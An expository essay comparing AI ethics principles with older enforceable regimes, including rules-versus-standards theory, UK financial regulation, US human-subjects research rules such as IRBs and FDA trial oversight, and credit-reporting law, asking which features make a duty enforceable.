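# Why AI ethics principles leave gaps that older sector rules had filled

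## Principles, rules and the features that make a duty enforceable

AI ethics principles are short statements of the values that people who build or use AI should respect, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Companies, governments and professional bodies published many of them between 2016 and 2022. Laws already covered some of the same concerns. A hospital that tries a new treatment on patients, an agency that keeps files on citizens and a shop that scans its customers' faces may each have duties that specify who must act, when, and what happens if they don't. Which features made those older duties enforceable, how well did they work in practice, and how many of those features do today's AI safety commitments share?

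The older regimes cover research on people, where the first code considered here dates from 1947; personal records, under the "fair information practices"; privacy promises on the web, which US authorities policed using the law against deception; and biometric data, under statutes in Illinois, Texas and Washington. The AI side consists of the ethics principles, the sector rules that apply to AI, AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and the laws on the most advanced models.

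The word "gap" has two senses in this comparison. It can mean a principle that nobody can enforce. If a company promises that its hiring software will be fair and the software then rejects an applicant, the applicant may be unable to identify any act that the promise ruled out, or anyone with the power to put it right. Such a principle needs a test and an enforcer. "Gap" can also mean that an older rule is enforceable within its own field but does not cover some AI activity, much as a speed limit for public roads does not apply in a private car park. Closing this second kind of gap means widening the rule's scope.

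### "Drive safely" and the speed limit

A principle, as used here, states a value to respect without specifying which acts satisfy it. An operational rule states a duty in a way that lets an outsider check whether someone has met it. "Drive safely" is a principle. "Drive no faster than 70 miles per hour on the motorway, or pay a fine" is an operational rule. Both are meant to make driving safer, but only the rule can be checked with a speed camera. Two motorists could argue indefinitely about whether driving at 80 miles per hour on a dry, empty road is safe.

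*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same pair of examples to introduce the choice facing governments that want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. With a numerical speed limit, drivers know before they set out what the law permits, and checking whether they complied is close to mechanical. If the law requires only a "reasonable speed", drivers must work out what that means, and somebody else decides afterwards, case by case, whether they got it right.

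The numerical speed limit catches the driver doing 80 on the empty road, who endangers hardly anyone, but misses the driver doing 65 in thick fog. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it omits conduct that its purpose does give reason to regulate. "Drive safely" usually avoids both faults because its scope matches the purpose exactly, but cautious people will do more than they need to and bold people less. Rules also tempt people to satisfy the test and ignore the aim. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner only during them.

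### Deciding before or after the event

The legal literature usually contrasts rules with "standards". A standard is an open-ended legal command, close to a principle enforced by a court or regulator. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. Kaplow treated detail as a separate question, because both a rule and the test a court works out under a standard can be very simple or very elaborate.

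A rule typically takes more work to create than a standard, because its drafters must find out in advance which conduct is right. A standard takes little work to create but a lot to use, because each person who wants to obey it must work out what it requires, and each adjudicator must do so again.

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 units of effort to write and 1 unit each time somebody applies it, while a standard takes 100 units to write and 10 to apply. The totals are equal after 100 uses, at 1,100 units each. After ten uses, the rule has taken 1,010 units and the standard 200. After a thousand, the rule has taken 2,000 and the standard 10,100. A rule therefore takes less effort overall for conduct that recurs often in much the same form, such as driving on a motorway, while a standard takes less for conduct that is rare or differs from case to case.

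Rapid change also favours a standard. Suppose new technology forces rule-makers to rewrite the rule after every 50 uses, while the standard can stay as it is. A thousand uses then require twenty versions of the rule, at a total cost of 21,000 units, while the standard still costs 10,100. At that rate the rule remains more expensive however many uses follow. On these figures, each version has to last for more than about 111 uses for a rule to cost less in the long run.

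The example adds all costs together, although the legislature pays to write the law and thousands of other people pay to apply it. It leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as the accident that the driver in the fog causes while obeying the limit. It also fixes the cost of applying a standard at 10 units, when in practice people learn from earlier decisions and the standard gradually becomes more like a rule. Finally, it omits the second half of Kaplow's argument, that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

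The calculation's most serious omission for AI ethics is enforcement, because it assumes that somebody applies the command. A principle that nobody applies costs 100 units to write and nothing after that, so it comes out as the cheapest option.

### Principles with a regulator behind them

Some regulators have chosen principles on purpose and had the power to enforce them. Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, studied the practice mainly through the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated financial firms in the United Kingdom. Black distinguishes three ways of wording a duty and illustrates them with a firm that carries out customers' orders to trade securities:

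- A bright-line rule would require the firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day.
- A principle would require it to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly.
- A detailed rule would keep the one-day deadline and add definitions of "customer" and "order", with a list of circumstances in which the firm may take longer.

The bright-line rule is easy to apply but also easy to dodge, since the firm can bundle small orders together until they pass the threshold. Black calls this "creative compliance", which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The detailed rule may fit the purpose better, but its list of conditions inevitably has gaps, and a determined firm will look for them. The principle is much harder to dodge, but how easy it is to apply depends on whether the firm and the regulator have the same idea of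 fairness. Black therefore rejects the common view that precise wording always brings certainty. Past a certain point, more precision adds complexity and inconsistency, and certainty comes from a shared understanding of what the words require. Black prefers tiers, with general principles at the top and detailed rules beneath them where they help.

A case from 2005 is good evidence that a regulator can enforce a principle. Five traders at Citigroup's London office had built a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting a number of markets for days. No specific rule forbade this, because nobody had imagined it, so the FSA relied on two of its eleven Principles for Business. These required firms to act with due care and diligence, and to organise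 themselves responsibly with adequate risk management. The FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit.

Still, the FSA had to show that the firm was at fault, and nobody else could have brought the case, because the law gave private parties no right to sue over a breach of a Principle. Enforcement therefore depended on the FSA's willingness to act, and Black gives several reasons why a regulator may be unwilling. A firm accused under a principle can reply that the regulator has watched it behave this way for years without complaint, and a regulator with weak political support may back off. It is also much easier for an inspector to point to a rule on the size of fire doors than to defend an opinion about what "a safe system of work" requires. Yet if the regulator punishes every slip, firms that cannot tell what counts as a breach will demand detailed rules,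 and the regime will become the kind of rulebook it was meant to replace.

The financial crisis then severely strained the British approach. Black (2010) recounts in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the FSA had defended principles partly by arguing that regulation focused on outcomes would adapt to fast-changing markets better than prescriptive rules. In practice, the FSA trusted banks' managers to make sensible decisions and concentrated on whether the right procedures and reporting lines existed. Its monitoring of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007, was supposed to be "close and continuous" but was remote and occasional.

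Afterwards the FSA dropped the "principles-based" label but kept all eleven Principles and changed its supervision. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA took on 30 per cent more supervisory staff, and between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and rejected 25 of them. Fines rose by 53 per cent in 2009–10.

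The same words were thus central to a lenient regime and then to a much stricter one. This is suggestive, but the markets and the politics changed at the same time, and stricter supervision does not prove better conduct. Nor does the crisis show that detailed rules would have worked. The FSA's handbook contained thousands of pages of them, and Black judges that rules-based regulation did not perform particularly well in the crisis either. The accounting scandal at Enron, a US energy company, is a similar case. The legal scholar David Kershaw, whose work Black cites, found that the relevant American and British accounting provisions were almost identical, although Britain had a reputation for principles and America for rules. The two systems differed in how people applied the provisions.

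Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles for frontier AI and moving towards rules over time. Their advice rests on seven assumptions. Four concern the technology and its developers: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are still young, developers are best placed to improve those practices, and developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Two concern regulators, who have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last is that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

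They want the law to make AI principles mandatory, regulators and outside parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. If developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, a principle that a developer both interprets and polices is a poor safeguard. One difficulty with the proposal is that regulators who are short of expertise would have to decide whether a developer's reading of "safe and secure" is good enough. Judging a practice may well take less knowledge than prescribing one, but the FSA's record with Northern Rock shows how readily a regulator can settle for checking that procedures exist.

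### Seven features for comparing regimes

If wording explains only part of how a duty works, a comparison must also cover the arrangements around the wording. The table lists seven features, using the speed limit as the example.

| Feature | Question it answers | Speed limit with a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | Who has to act? | The driver |
| Clear trigger | When does the duty begin? | On entering a road with a limit |
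| Conduct an outsider can check | Could a stranger tell compliance from breach? | Speed, in miles per hour |
| Record left behind | What evidence remains afterwards? | A camera image with the speed and time |
| Independent reviewer | Who examines the evidence, free of the duty-holder's control? | A police officer, then a court if the driver objects |
| Enforcer with power to act | Who can compel or punish? | The police and the courts |
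| Consequence fixed in advance | What does a breach cost? | A fine from a published scale |

A roadside poster with the words "Drive safely" has a duty-holder and a trigger, at least loosely, and none of the other five.

Real regimes often have only some of these features. A company may keep excellent records that no outsider can see, or a review committee may find serious fault but have no power to stop anything. Where the law provides a private right of action, affected people can sue without waiting for a government body to act. A consequence fixed in advance helps them judge whether a case is worth bringing, but it also helps companies work out what a breach will cost. Black describes how firms that treat compliance as risk management can start asking whether they are likely to get away with an action instead of whether it is right. Such firms may treat a small fixed penalty as little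 more than a fee.

The seven features are a tool for comparison, and only the history of actual regimes can show whether it is a good one. The Citigroup case already counts against treating all seven as necessary. The case had a named firm, a record of the trades, and a regulator, the FSA, that could investigate and punish. Enforcement succeeded even though "due care and diligence" gave an outsider no precise test to apply beforehand and the FSA decided the size of the penalty. Northern Rock is a warning against treating the features as sufficient, since the bank had an independent reviewer with extensive powers who barely scrutinised it.

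A score out of seven would mean little, because the absence of an enforcer may matter far more than the absence of a fixed penalty. The features also don't measure a regime's scope or merit. A regime could have all seven and still miss the AI activity that someone is worried about. A law could also require every company to file a signed safety form by a set date, with an inspector to check the signature and a fixed fine for lateness, without making anyone safer.

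## Research on people: from ethical codes to approval in advance, 1947 to 2026

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for crimes that included lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. In August 1947 it convicted 16 of them. Its judgment also listed ten conditions that any experiment on people must meet, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and makes everyone who starts, directs or works on the experiment responsible for ensuring it. Others require that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, that the subject be free to leave, and that the scientist in charge be ready to stop if injury or death looks likely.

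The Code was more exact than most statements of principle because it specified who had the duty to obtain consent. But the tribunal had no further experiments to judge, and no American agency was responsible for applying the Code to research at home. In February 1953 the US Secretary of Defense adopted it for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but the document was stamped "Top Secret", so volunteers without a security clearance could not have read or invoked the policy. Records were also poor. The government sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, mostly to advance medicine, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in *Findings 1-7* that only fragmentary information survives about most of them.

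The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted its own code for doctors, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. It was looser than the Nuremberg Code in requiring doctors who combined research with treatment to obtain the patient's consent only "if at all possible" and consistent with the patient's psychology. A 1975 revision added review by an independent committee. The association had no power to stop a study or punish a researcher.

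Neither code stopped the syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. The US Public Health Service began it in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute, to record how the disease progresses. The study included 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without it, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. Researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood", and offered them free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance for taking part. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice and becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it. In 1936 they had already asked local doctors not to treat the men, according to the University of South Florida's *Tuskegee timeline*.

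The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg judgment and eight after Helsinki. The researchers had been publishing their findings since the 1930s, so secrecy does not explain why it lasted. From 1966 the Public Health Service required committees to review research before awarding grants for it, but it ran the Tuskegee study itself rather than funding it through a grant. In 1969 the government convened a panel of doctors, who examined the study and advised continuing it. The study ended only after the Associated Press reported on it in July 1972. A new panel recommended stopping it that October, and the government announced its end a month later. In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit by the men in the study and their families for $10 million.

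Anyone who compared the study with the first condition of the Nuremberg Code could have seen the breach, so more precise wording would have added little. The men needed a reviewer outside the Public Health Service who was required to examine the study and had the power to stop it.

### Rules first, principles afterwards

The United States already had some binding law on medical experiments. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the country, Congress tightened control of drug testing and required consent from most participants. On 30 May 1974, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare published broader rules, which covered all research on people that it funded. They made committee review, previously a policy, a legal condition of funding.

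Six weeks later, on 12 July 1974, the U.S. Congress's *National Research Act* became law. It gave the review committees a statutory basis and their current name, institutional review boards (IRBs). Every organisation applying to the department to fund biomedical or behavioural research on people had to show that it had set up an IRB. The department had 240 days to issue the necessary regulations. The Act also created a commission of eleven members, only five of them researchers on human subjects, to identify the "basic ethical principles" for such research.

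The commission's answer, the Belmont Report, is dated 30 September 1978, and the government formally published it on 18 April 1979. It states three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who can't. Beneficence requires them to limit harm and increase benefit, and justice requires a fair distribution of the burdens and rewards of research. When the report was published, the regulations had already been in force for more than four years. This matters for anyone who takes Belmont as a model for AI ethics, because its principles joined a system that already had committees, paperwork and the possible loss of funding as a penalty.

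The department revised its regulations in 1981 to reflect the report. In 1991 other federal agencies adopted the core of these regulations, which is why it is called the Common Rule. The government revised the rule again in 2017, and most of the changes took effect in January 2019.

### One study under the Common Rule

Suppose a university psychologist wins a federal grant to keep 60 adults awake for 36 hours and test their memory. The psychologist must first find out whether the Common Rule applies. Its current text, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living individual whom the researcher studies through direct contact or intervention, or through identifiable private information. The sleep study meets both definitions. Journalism and oral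 history about particular people don't count as research, and the rule exempts many surveys. It also exempts some "benign" experiments that are brief, harmless and painless, but the sleep study doesn't qualify because 36 hours without sleep is too demanding.

The university must already have given the government a written assurance, signed by someone with authority to bind the university, that it will follow the rule. For this grant, it must also certify that an IRB has approved the study. The psychologist cannot begin until the funding agency has received the certification.

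The board has at least five members. One must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and one must have no other connection with the university, personally or through close family. Nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in reviewing a project. For a study like this one, a majority of the members present at a properly constituted meeting must vote in favour, after deciding that it meets these conditions:

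- The design keeps risks to participants as low as sound research allows.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is equitable.
- The researcher will seek informed consent from each participant and document it, unless the rule permits a waiver.
- Where appropriate, the plan includes monitoring of the data for safety and protection of privacy.

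People vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners or children, need extra safeguards. In the sleep study, the board might exclude people with epilepsy, forbid the psychologist to recruit students whose work she marks, and require taxis home for participants too tired to drive.

Words such as "reasonable" and "equitable" are standards in Kaplow's sense, and two careful boards could disagree about how they apply to the same study, but the Common Rule specifies the procedure exactly. The minutes must record attendance, votes and the reasons for any changes, so an inspector can easily check whether a board voted before the study began, even when the inspector cannot prove that a risk was reasonable. The board also decides what the words require before anyone is at risk, whereas a court would decide afterwards.

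The rules on consent are more detailed. The psychologist must explain the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and benefits, and how far she will keep records confidential. She must tell participants that they can refuse or leave without penalty. If the study carries more than minimal risk, she must also explain whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries. She must put the most important information first and use language that participants understand. Participants normally sign a form and receive a copy, and the form must not ask them to give up any legal rights.

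The board continues to oversee the study after approving it. It must review a study of this kind at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains, and it can send someone to observe. The psychologist needs the board's agreement before changing the procedure, except to remove an immediate danger. If she departs from the approved plan, or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or end its approval. It must promptly report any such decision to the university and the funding agency. University officials can forbid a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one without it.

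In addition to the board's oversight, the agency funding the research can inspect the records, which the university must keep for at least three years after the research ends. The agency can suspend or terminate funding if the university has materially failed to comply, and can count that failure against future applications. The rule gives participants no right to sue for a breach, although they may have an ordinary negligence claim.

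Under the rule, a board weighing risks should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. In the sleep study, it would consider a participant's drive home, but not whether an army might use the results to keep soldiers awake for longer. The rule also applies mainly to federally funded research. If a mattress company paid for the same experiment, federal agencies might have no say. The *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would have covered all research on people, whatever its setting or source of funds, but Congress did not pass it. Coverage and practice remain patchy, including in AI research. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) examined AI papers with human participants and found that about a quarter reported independent ethical review.

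### A drug trial under FDA rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates trials of new drugs whoever pays for them. A company that wants to test a new sleeping pill with its own money must first send the FDA an application containing the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, the plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may go ahead, provided that an IRB has also approved it. Participants must give informed consent under FDA rules that closely resemble the Common Rule's.

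The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or stops one already under way. For a first trial in people, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. For later, larger trials, the grounds also include a design that plainly cannot answer the trial's question. The company must then address the problems and wait for the FDA's permission to proceed.

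During the trial, the company has to report unexpected serious reactions that the drug may have caused, within 15 days in most cases and seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. FDA inspectors can visit the company, the doctors and the IRB, and compare the reported results with patients' own records. The agency can begin proceedings to bar a doctor who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules from testing further drugs. It can also exclude unreliable data when it decides whether the company may sell the drug, and can refuse approval if a trial failed to protect its participants' rights or safety, even if the company has spent years and many millions of dollars on the trial.

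The two systems differ in what happens when the reviewer does not act. A study cannot start until an IRB votes to approve it, so inaction by the board protects participants and delays the researcher. If the FDA does nothing for 30 days, the trial needs no further clearance from the agency to begin. The 30-day limit protects companies from endless delay, but the safeguard then depends on the FDA having enough staff to read each application in time.

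### The suspension at Johns Hopkins

In the spring of 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for a federally funded asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug doctors had once used to treat high blood pressure. She developed a cough, then severe lung damage, and died on 2 June.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the federal health department, found that the researchers and the IRB had missed published reports from the 1950s linking the drug to lung damage. It also found that the consent form did not make clear that inhaling the drug was experimental, and that the university's boards had not properly discussed most studies at their meetings. On 19 July it suspended the assurance covering nearly all federally supported research on people at Hopkins's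 medical institutions, more than 2,000 studies, except where stopping would harm the participants. Less than a week later it allowed research to resume in stages under a corrective plan, with the boards re-examining many of the studies.

The case is strong evidence that the Common Rule had force. Hopkins received more federal research money than any other university, and one office halted its work within seven weeks of Roche's death. Because the sanction fell on the whole institution, it gave administrators and researchers in other departments a reason to care about the quality of the review boards. The case is much weaker evidence that approval in advance prevents harm, since an IRB had approved the study that killed Roche.

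Such force has become rare. For *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, counted inspections of IRBs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA completed 1,599, or about 133 a year. OHRP completed 88, or about seven a year, so in a typical year it inspected fewer than 1 per cent of the boards it oversaw. It had about 21 staff, of whom three or four worked on compliance. The FDA restricted the work of eight boards over the 12 years. OHRP found fault with the board's conduct in 52 per cent of its routine inspections, but its officials told GAO that it had imposed no restrictions on any board or institution. Some institutions may have corrected their faults without a penalty, and two organisations closed their boards after inspections. Even so, universities had little recent reason to fear action like that taken against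 Hopkins.

OHRP has also found it hard to enforce the rule's more open-ended requirements. A trial at 22 American sites compared higher and lower levels of oxygen for premature babies, all within accepted medical guidelines. More babies died in the low-oxygen group, while eye disease was more common in the high-oxygen group. In 2013 OHRP found that consent forms approved at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had left out these "reasonably foreseeable risks". It then put its compliance action on hold until it could publish guidance on what the phrase meant. OHRP issued a draft in 2014, and GAO reported in January 2023 that OHRP was still working on the final version.

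### Posting results, a duty nobody has to satisfy in advance

Researchers have often left disappointing trials unpublished, which makes treatments look better than they are. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017, and the first results under them were due a year later.

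As written, this duty has nearly all the features of an enforceable rule. It falls on a named sponsor and begins on a recorded date. Anyone can check online whether results have appeared. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked whether sponsors had reported results for every trial they could identify as due. They downloaded the entire register at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019, and wrote software to apply the legal definitions to each entry. They left out trials with an official extension and those whose status they could not establish from public data. Of the 4,209 trials due by 16 September 2019, sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722, or 40.9 per cent. Including late results, the total was 2,686,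 or 63.8 per cent. The proportion on time had not improved since July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the new regulations. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for "voluntary compliance" and would focus on the trials that mattered most for risk or public health.

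Weak enforcement is a plausible explanation for the poor figures, but the study could not test it, because no group of sponsors had faced fines. The differences between sponsors suggest another influence as well, since all of them faced the same unused penalty. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Large sponsors probably have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31.4 per cent reported on time.

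Later checks found limited progress. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that about half had posted their results late or not at all. The FDA published its first formal notice of noncompliance, to the drug company Acceleron, in April 2021. By the end of 2024 it had published only a handful of these notices and had announced no fines. According to the agency, most sponsors that received a preliminary warning letter then posted their results. This suggests that even a mild warning to an individual sponsor can work, although the FDA chose whom to warn and wrote to few of the late sponsors.

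A researcher who lacks IRB approval cannot lawfully start a covered study, and usually cannot get the grant money either. A sponsor that ignores the deadline for posting results already has its data, and loses nothing until an official decides to act. Requiring approval in advance therefore secures basic compliance with far less effort from the enforcer. The comparison is imperfect because no one has counted unapproved studies as thoroughly as DeVito and colleagues counted missing results, and because it is easier to verify that a board approved a study than that the study was conducted as the board intended.

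### Do review boards protect people?

GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed whether this approval makes research safer, although official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations. The faults that the FDA cited most often in its warnings and restrictions were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, but a board that keeps perfect minutes could still have poor judgement. GAO cites four reviews of the research literature, none of which found a validated measure of how well boards protect participants. Most of the boards that GAO interviewed collected performance data, but mainly on workload, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance.

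It is hard to measure how well review boards work. Serious injuries are uncommon in most studies, and researchers, sponsors and hospitals also work to prevent them, so a safe study does not prove that the board helped. An injury does not prove that the board failed either, because an honest experiment can carry a risk that nobody could foresee. A controlled comparison would mean running some studies without review, which the regulations forbid for most of the research that matters. Some experts suggest sending boards invented proposals with ethical flaws to see whether they notice. GAO tried something similar in 2009, when its investigators submitted a plan for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, meaning boards with no ties to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. One of the three approved it, and later closed. The test showed that a board could meet the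 formal requirements and still miss an elaborate fake, but three boards are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

The burdens of advance approval are easier to see. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the process required about 4,680 hours of staff time. One board exempted the study from review and another rejected it as too risky. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, while only 12 per cent required a change of procedure or substance. Delay can also harm people by postponing the discovery that a treatment works or that a common one is dangerous.

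Defenders of the boards can reasonably argue that the number of changes boards demand understates their effect. A researcher who expects a review may drop a dangerous idea before writing it down, and nobody records the studies that were never proposed. Tuskegee shows what researchers could do without an effective outside check. But newspapers, lawsuits and medical training have also changed since then, so Tuskegee does not show how much of the improvement came from the boards, and it does not justify 43 separate reviews of one low-risk study.

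The government has accepted part of the complaint about delay. The revised Common Rule exempts more low-risk research and drops annual review for many minimal-risk studies. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies run at more than one American site have had to use a single board. This removes the duplication that Green and colleagues met, but a second board can no longer notice what the first one missed. It may also send more work to independent boards, which charge for reviews and may have a commercial reason to please researchers. Their share of the drug research that GAO examined rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021.

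It is still unclear how effective the review boards are. Officials and experts discussed ways to measure this in 2023 and 2024, and GAO then closed its recommendation on the subject, although the health department had adopted no new measure. GAO's three other recommendations, on inspections and the data used to plan them, were still open in December 2025, and OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its work. The FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. It decided to guarantee an inspection every five years only for independent boards. These boards were reviewing about half of the clinical research the FDA regulates but had made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it chose to inspect.

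## Fair information practices: one list of principles, several laws, from 1970

Banks, employers and government offices keep too many personal records for a committee to approve every entry in advance, as it can with a drug trial. Rules on these records have therefore relied heavily on the people they describe to find mistakes and demand corrections. Many of these rules draw on the fair information practices, a list of principles from 1973.

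Elliot Richardson, then the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up an advisory committee because of growing concern that computerised files could harm people's privacy and their right to fair treatment. It first met in spring 1972 and heard more than 100 witnesses. Probably most of its members felt no urgency at the start, but they came to agree that computers were making it easier for record-keepers to affect people and harder for people to affect the records. Their report, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, set out five practices:

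- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct or amend a record about them.
- An organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on personal records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

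These are principles rather than operational rules. The right to correct a record, for example, does not specify who decides whether an entry is wrong, how long the organisation may take, or what it owes to someone it ignores. Daniel Solove and Chris Hoofnagle wanted American law to rely more on the practices, but still called them "very general principles" in *A Model Regime of Privacy Protection* (2006). Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, regards them as the foundation of modern privacy law. In *Fair AI Practices*, published in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that the 1973 report created no new rights and depended on others to act. He compares it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also has five principles.

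The committee asked Congress to back the list with a "Code of Fair Information Practice" that set out detailed duties. Each organisation would name one person responsible for a system of records, log every access to the data, and publish a description of the system once a year. A breach would carry civil and criminal penalties, and courts could issue injunctions to prevent one. People could sue, alone or in class actions, for their actual losses, punitive damages and "liquidated" damages, meaning a sum fixed in advance. If they won, they could recover their lawyers' fees.

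In a chapter called *Safeguards for Privacy*, the committee explained why it wanted these remedies. Someone whom a bank or employer turns away may never learn that a record was the cause. Those who find out have little reason to sue unless they can claim substantial damages, because few can afford to take on a well-defended organisation for "moral satisfaction". The committee considered a federal agency to license every computerised system of personal records, but rejected the idea as complicated and costly, and doubted that the public would support it. It relied on lawsuits instead, so the damages had to be large enough to make suing worthwhile.

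Congress never passed the general Code. Instead, the United States put the principles into many separate laws, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*. So whether anyone can enforce the right to correct a record depends on which law covers that record.

### A wrong entry at a credit bureau

One such law was already in force. Congress had passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970, before the committee existed. It regulates consumer reporting agencies, often called credit bureaus, which compile files on people and sell reports to lenders, insurers and employers. (Lawyers have since argued that it also covers some AI hiring scores.)

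Suppose a lender confuses a nurse called Ruth with somebody of the same name, and tells a credit bureau that she failed to repay $4,000. A bank reads the bureau's report and refuses her a car loan. Federal law, as set out in the U.S. Code, now requires the bank to tell her about the refusal and give her the bureau's name, address and telephone number, along with any credit score it used. The bank must also tell her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute what is in it. The 1970 version required the bank to tell her only about the refusal and the bureau's name and address, but even that dealt with the problem of the hidden record, which is why the committee cited it.

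Ruth has 60 days from the bank's notice to ask for the free copy. The section headed *Disclosures to consumers* requires the bureau to show her all the information in her file, with a few exceptions such as certain risk scores. In 1973 the committee complained that the Act did not let people inspect and copy their own records. Until 1996, according to a notice in the Federal Register, a bureau had to reveal only the "nature and substance" of a file.

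She finds the $4,000 debt and disputes it. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* then sets a timetable:

1. Within five business days, the bureau must pass the dispute to the lender, with all the relevant information Ruth has sent.
2. Within 30 days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must complete a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge. It gets up to 15 more days if Ruth sends further relevant information during that period.
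3. If the entry turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or if the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau must promptly correct or delete it.
4. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau must send Ruth the result in writing, with a report based on the revised file.

The bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell Ruth. She can also have the bureau notify anyone who received the faulty report in the previous six months, or the previous two years if it was for a job. If the bureau sides with the lender, she can add a short statement of her own, and later reports that include the debt must note that she disputes it.

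Ruth does not have to prove that she never borrowed the money. If the lender ignores the bureau's inquiry and the bureau has no other evidence, the bureau must delete the entry. The lender's silence therefore helps her, much as a delayed vote by an institutional review board protects participants, because the study cannot begin without the board's approval.

It is easier to check whether a bureau met the deadline than whether its investigation was "reasonable". A bureau might ask the lender whether the debt is real, receive only a "yes" and close the case in a week. If Ruth thinks that was inadequate, a court may have to decide. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study whether bureaus and lenders were following the dispute procedure.

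### What a breach costs the bureau

If the bureau broke the law wilfully, Ruth can recover either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*. The court can add punitive damages and make the bureau pay her lawyer. If the bureau was negligent, she can recover only her actual losses and legal costs. She must sue within two years of discovering the breach and within five years of the breach.

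The 1970 Act had neither the 30-day deadline nor the $100 minimum. It required bureaus to reinvestigate "within a reasonable period of time" and to pay for actual losses, with punitive damages possible for wilful breaches. Congress added the fixed deadline and the fixed range of damages in 1996. These changes turned an open-ended standard into something much closer to a rule, the sequence Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI.

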